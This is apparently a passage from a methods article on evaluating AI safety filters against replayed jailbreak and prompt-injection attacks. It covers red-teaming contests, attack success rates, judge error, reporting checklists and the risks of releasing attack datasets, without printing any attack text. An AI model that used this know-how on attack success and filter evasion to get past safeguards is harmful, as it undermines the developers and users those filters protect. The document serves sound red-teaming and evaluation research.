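Fine-tuning an older model, Mistral-7B, on parts of the data raised the share of its code that was secure from 72.6 to 86.0 percent and the share of malicious requests it refused from 57.1 to 73.9 percent. To learn whether having several defenders helped, someone would have to train another copy of the model on the same number of conversations with only one defender.

Labeling was difficult. An automatic tool looked for insecure code, and three experts judged each remaining conversation. In the published agreement figures, a majority of the experts counted 593 conversations as attacks, but 369 of those decisions were two to one. The contest format also gave attackers a reason to save their best ideas for the final, because defenders learned to stop the attacks that had done best in earlier tournaments. Goyal and colleagues suggest counting every tournament toward the final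 ranking.

### What to report

A paper or system card (the document a developer publishes about a model's tests) that relies on reused attacks should state:

- which defenses the attackers faced, when, and what feedback they got;
- how many people or programs wrote the attacks, and whether the file holds all attempts, working attempts or only evading ones;
- the version and threshold of the tested filter, its false-positive rate, and the harmless texts used to measure it;
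- whether the tested filter shares a base model with the source filter, or trained on any of the attacks;
- the result with no defense in place;
- how many tries each attack got, who or what judged success, and how often that judge errs on each system;
- whether anyone attacked the tested filter directly, and with how much effort.

The number of tries can change a result more than the defense does. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B 160 requests without a jailbreak, 50 times each, at a setting that makes answers vary. For 83 percent of the requests, the judge counted at least one answer as a success. An earlier study, which used a different judge, found a 31 percent success rate for single tries.

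Errors by the judge can also make two equally safe systems appear to differ. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example where attacks truly succeed half the time on both systems, and the judge is 80 percent accurate on both. Suppose that on one system the judge recognizes 90 percent of the real successes and mistakes 30 percent of the failures for successes, so the measured attack success rate (ASR) is 60 percent. If those figures are 76 and 16 percent on the other system, its measured ASR is 46 percent.

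The wording of a claim should match what was replayed:

| Result | Wording it supports | Wording it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| B flags 95% of attacks written against A | "B flagged 95 percent of these attacks on A, at a 1 percent false-positive rate" | "B stops 95 percent of attacks" |
| B outscores A on attacks written against A | "B catches many attacks that got past A" | "B is more robust than A" |
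| No stored attack works, with or without B | "The model resists these attacks" | "B protects the model" |
| One stored attack gets past B and does its harm | "B has this weakness" | "B is as weak as A" |

### What to release

Other researchers can check a replay only if they can get the attacks, but a public file of working attacks also helps attackers. Abdelnabi and colleagues released everything under a license with almost no restrictions, having told participants that their entries would become public. They argue that the risk is limited because the attacks have one narrow aim in a simulated email program. Pfister and colleagues released the Gandalf attacks under a license that forbids using them against a system without its owner's consent, but this will do little to stop people who are willing to violate the license.

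The organizers of the 13-model competition were more cautious. They published their testing software and 95 attacks on Qwen that had worked on none of the closed models. Only the British and American government institutes for AI security and standards receive the full data. This selection limits the harm but makes the public attacks a biased sample. A new defense could do well on them and still fail on the attacks the organizers kept back.

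Publishing the techniques without the attacks doesn't fully solve the problem either, since the taxonomy experiment turned a list of techniques into working attacks. A safer option is to withhold the attack text, number the attacks, and publish which ones each filter caught. Other researchers could then measure how much the filters' misses overlap, but they couldn't test a new filter.

The organizers can keep the attacks private and test new filters themselves, as the 13-model competition's organizers offer to do on request. Developers then have to trust the organizers with access to their filters. The organizers have to limit how often each developer may submit, because a developer who sees a score after every change can gradually fit a filter to the attacks without ever reading them.
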